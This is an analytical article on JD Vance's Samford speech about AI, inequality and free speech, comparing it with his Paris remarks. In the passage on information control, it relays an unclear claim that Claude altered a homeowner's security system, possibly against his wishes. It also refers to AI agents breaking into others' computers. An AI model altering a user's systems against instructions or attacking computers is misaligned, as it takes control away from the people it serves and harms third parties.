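By December, Vance had changed his explanation for the defeat. At Samford, he said voters had seen too many Republicans as "indifferent to their struggles". He talked about fuel prices but did not mention Iran, and he did not blame Trump. RedState's *JD Vance at Samford* (2026) quotes him as saying that voters agreed with Trump about corruption but wanted the whole government "to move faster". He also said 80% of American parents in the 1980s had expected their children to be better off than they were, and only 25% did now.

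His earlier remarks about the war had annoyed Trump, who rebuked him for stopping short of saying it was right to start it, according to Hindustan Times' *Vance Embraces Economic Populism as Solution to GOP's Political Woes*, a *Wall Street Journal* report. The remarks also came close to breaking the rule he had described to Douthat in June, against publicly complaining about Trump's decisions. He was therefore willing to distance himself from a policy he thought had lost an election, but he had not done the same with the administration's AI policy.

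### What Vance said about AI

Vance built the 40-minute speech around three "lies" he said Washington tells. The first was labelling, in which politicians kill an idea by calling it a name such as "socialist". The second was rationalisation, in which powerful people persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is good for the country. He discussed AI under the third, distraction, which he said keeps people "arguing about the wrong things".

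He gave two examples of distraction in the debate about AI: fears that it will take people's jobs and that foreign adversaries will get hold of it or take the lead. The AP wrote that he played both down. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, says he accepted both as valid. Either way, he asked, "Not what these machines can do, but who do they answer to?" and thought the two fears mattered less than who would benefit from AI and who would control it.

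On the first of those questions, Vance said he believed AI would create great prosperity but could also "create extraordinary inequality of wealth". He said robots would not take every job but "could turn us into wage slaves in our own country". He does not explain the phrase in the published quotations. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026), a Russian report, interprets it as a metaphor for people who are free and paid but have almost no choice of work or way to improve their lives, because the owners of AI hold the economic power.

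AI could hold wages down without putting many people out of work. Suppose a company pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and software can do the same work for $40,000. She might keep her job, but only by accepting something close to $40,000, and the company's owners would keep the difference. Her pay would fall because the software could replace her, which is a problem for Vance's argument. Anyone who fears wage slavery should also take seriously the fear of replacement, which he called a distraction.

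He then turned to control over information. He said the people who create nearly every powerful model, with "the possible exception of Elon Musk", are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". They would build their worldview into every search and every chat, he said, unless they were accountable to the American people.

Vance's example was a claim that Claude, Anthropic's model, had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, an automated roundup of the coverage, notes that news outlets repeated the claim without further detail. It is therefore unclear whether the homeowner asked for the change, Claude followed a rule set by Anthropic, or Claude made a mistake. Vance used the case only as an example of bias, but if Claude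 changed the system against the owner's wishes, it is also a small example of an AI system escaping its user's control.

He ended the passage by citing Genesis, in which he said God put man and "not a machine" in charge of the world. He expected superintelligence to be "just fine", as long as people remembered that "man must be in control of the robots". The White House had used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general since Trump's order in September, so Vance may have meant only that AI would turn out well. His remark does not show that he had considered systems far more capable than any human and concluded that they were safe.

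The reassurance also depends on humans staying in control of AI, which is the main point in dispute. Most people who fear losing control would agree that AI could be fine if humans kept it, but they doubt that anyone knows how to ensure that. Vance said the administration had governed "accordingly" and pointed out that censorship on social media was at an all-time low. The level of censorship has no bearing on whether a company can stop its agents from attacking someone else's computers.

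### What he asked Congress to do

Vance called on both parties in Congress to pass "protections for free speech in the age of S.I." (superintelligence). Otherwise, he said, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history". He added, "Let's protect working people first by protecting their right to the First Amendment".

For workers, the request would protect only their speech. In the published accounts, Vance did not ask for a law on wages or layoffs, for tests of new models or for any other safety rule. He also made other requests of the new Congress that did not concern AI. Semblen's roundup mentions a cap on credit card interest, a tax credit for people who care for relatives, health subsidies paid directly to Americans, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

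Vance named no bill in the quoted remarks and did not say what the law should forbid. His warning about a Democratic president suggests a law that would stop officials from pressing AI companies to suppress opinions. The First Amendment already bars much of this pressure, though a new law could add penalties or make it easier for people to sue. Such a law would put almost no burden on AI developers.

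His complaint about secular and progressive developers suggests a law that would bind the companies instead, perhaps by requiring politically neutral chatbots. Such a law would regulate AI in the ordinary sense and would be much harder to defend in court. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from having a point of view, and a developer could argue that its model's answers are the company's own speech. Officials would also have to decide what counts as neutral, a problem Vance had already raised by promising unbiased AI in his Paris remarks. Requiring companies to disclose how they shape their models' answers would avoid some of these problems, but he did not suggest this.

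The nearest match is the national standard against censorship that Trump had asked Congress for in his December 2025 order. But Trump also wanted the standard to protect children and respect copyright. Vance had worried about children and chatbots since 2024, and about musicians when he spoke to Theo Von, but at Samford he reportedly asked for neither protection. Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance Soft-Launches 2028 With a Gaslighting, Jesus-Inflected Speech* reports that he did mention his own children, saying that he and his wife had looked for Christian schools so that they would not have screens in the classroom.

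### Samford compared with Paris

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | Samford, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will not replace people, and wages will rise | AI will not take every job but could create "wage slaves" |
| AI companies | Incumbents may want rules that protect them | Developers will build in their own views unless they are accountable |
| Bias | The administration will ensure that American AI is unbiased | Congress should protect free speech |
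| Regulation | Too much could kill the industry | One law, on speech |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | People must stay in control of the robots |
| Foreign rivals | Protect AI from theft and misuse | A distraction from more important questions |

Vance's forecast for jobs had hardly changed, but he was less confident about pay. In Paris he had expected AI to make workers more productive and therefore better paid. At Samford he still expected AI to make the country richer, but he admitted that the owners might keep most of the gains. He had told the *New York Post* in September that he feared inequality, and he repeated this in the Samford speech, which many people took as the start of a presidential campaign. He still offered no remedy specific to AI.

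His reason for distrusting AI companies had also changed. In Paris he suspected established firms of wanting rules that would protect their profits, while at Samford he objected to the beliefs of the people who run them. His exception for Musk is awkward because, although Musk's politics may differ from those of other developers, users of his chatbot have no more say over its answers than users of Claude. And if the danger is that AI will make its owners extraordinarily rich, there is little reason to exempt Musk, the richest man in the world.

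Vance had already promised in Paris that American AI would never restrict free speech, and ideological bias was the third of his four points there. The New Republic was therefore mistaken when it contrasted the two speeches and wrote that Samford appeared to be the first time he had favoured free speech "during the artificial intelligence era". At Samford he added the complaint about secular views, which suited a Christian university, and the request to Congress. His remedy had changed more than his complaint. As a senator he had looked to open models to counter bias, and now he wanted a law.

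Vance had left loss of control out of his Paris speech but raised it with Steve Deace in September, when he also promised to hold the companies accountable. At Samford he again said that people must stay in control, but he called for holding developers accountable for their worldview. He is not reported to have mentioned the summer's break-ins, which were the best evidence that human control could fail.

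The most surprising change was in how Vance spoke about foreign rivals. In Rome he had doubted that America could pause, because China might carry on, and as recently as September he had talked about a long-term race. If he now believed that worrying about rivals distracted people from more important questions, he had weakened his main argument against slowing down. He may not have meant to go that far, since he had also said in July 2025 that comparisons with China could become a distraction, and he kept making the race argument afterwards.

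Vance also had a political reason to play down foreign threats that day. The AP reports that lawmakers were questioning Jensen Huang, the reinstated chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about possible national security risks. Trump had pushed for Huang to keep his job, and Vance had played a key part in that effort.

### A turn towards regulation, or the old agenda?

A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail says Vance warned that "unregulated" AI could turn Americans into wage slaves. The word "unregulated" is Reuters's own and does not appear in the remarks it quotes, so it is not evidence that he had come to see regulation as the solution. Similarly, CNews paraphrases him as saying that the outcome depends on whose interests regulation serves, but the passage it quotes refers only to decisions by Americans.

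There is better evidence that he had moved. He asked Congress for a law on AI and said that wealth inequality was a problem "that Republicans can no longer ignore". He also offered to work with Democrats who were serious about helping working people. The day before the speech, he had met Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive senator-elect whom he had called "very, very evil" during the campaign. The conservative podcaster Ben Shapiro said the speech was "not in any way conservative" and compared Vance to James Talarico, the Democratic senator-elect from Texas. But Vance spent much of the speech on health care and the cost of living, so Shapiro's reaction is weak evidence of a shift on AI in particular.

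Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning site, thought Vance was straining to address voters' worries about AI while serving an administration closely tied to the technology industry. It mocked the idea that people should worry more about losing their freedom of speech than about losing their jobs to AI. It also said Peter Thiel had funded Vance's "entire career", an exaggeration, since Vance had other employers and backers. Its criticism of his priorities is stronger, because Vance described dangers to both workers' pay and free speech but asked for a law only to protect free speech.

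The old-agenda reading fits better on policy. Trump had already asked Congress to prevent censorship by AI, and Vance added no duty for developers to test their models or share their profits. Vance did change his view on economics, as he no longer assumed that more productive workers would be better paid. That admission does not commit him to regulating AI models, because he could respond with tax cuts for workers, wider share ownership or stronger unions. At Samford he did not connect any of his economic proposals to AI.

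### Prospects for 2028

Vance said he would decide in the new year whether to run for president. He had led the Republican field in polls during the first year of Trump's second term, but more recent surveys put Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, about level with him. Semblen's roundup cites a *Washington Times* report that traders on the betting site Kalshi gave Vance a 32% chance of the nomination, down from roughly 50%. Rubio has said he won't challenge Vance, so the gap between them may matter less than it seems.

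Trump said Vance "did a very good job" at Samford, but he had not endorsed Vance and had repeatedly praised Rubio. Trump's opinion limits what Vance can say about AI, because the president presents himself as AI's champion and had dismissed as a hoax warnings that it might destroy humanity. Vance also needs voters who are angry about the economy. Wade Miller of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, defended the speech by saying that no party could win a majority without dealing with issues such as wealth inequality.

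A law on free speech is one of the few AI measures that might please all of these people. It fits Trump's request to Congress and the Christian right's distrust of secular developers, and if it restrained only officials, AI investors would have little reason to object. Rules on wages or on the release of new models would divide the same people. This may explain why Vance chose free speech, though he had complained about bias long before a nomination was at stake.

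From January, a free speech law would also need Democratic votes, though Vance had presented it as protection against the next Democratic president. Democrats might ask for something in return, such as safety tests or help for workers harmed by AI. Vance would then have to decide how much regulation to accept.
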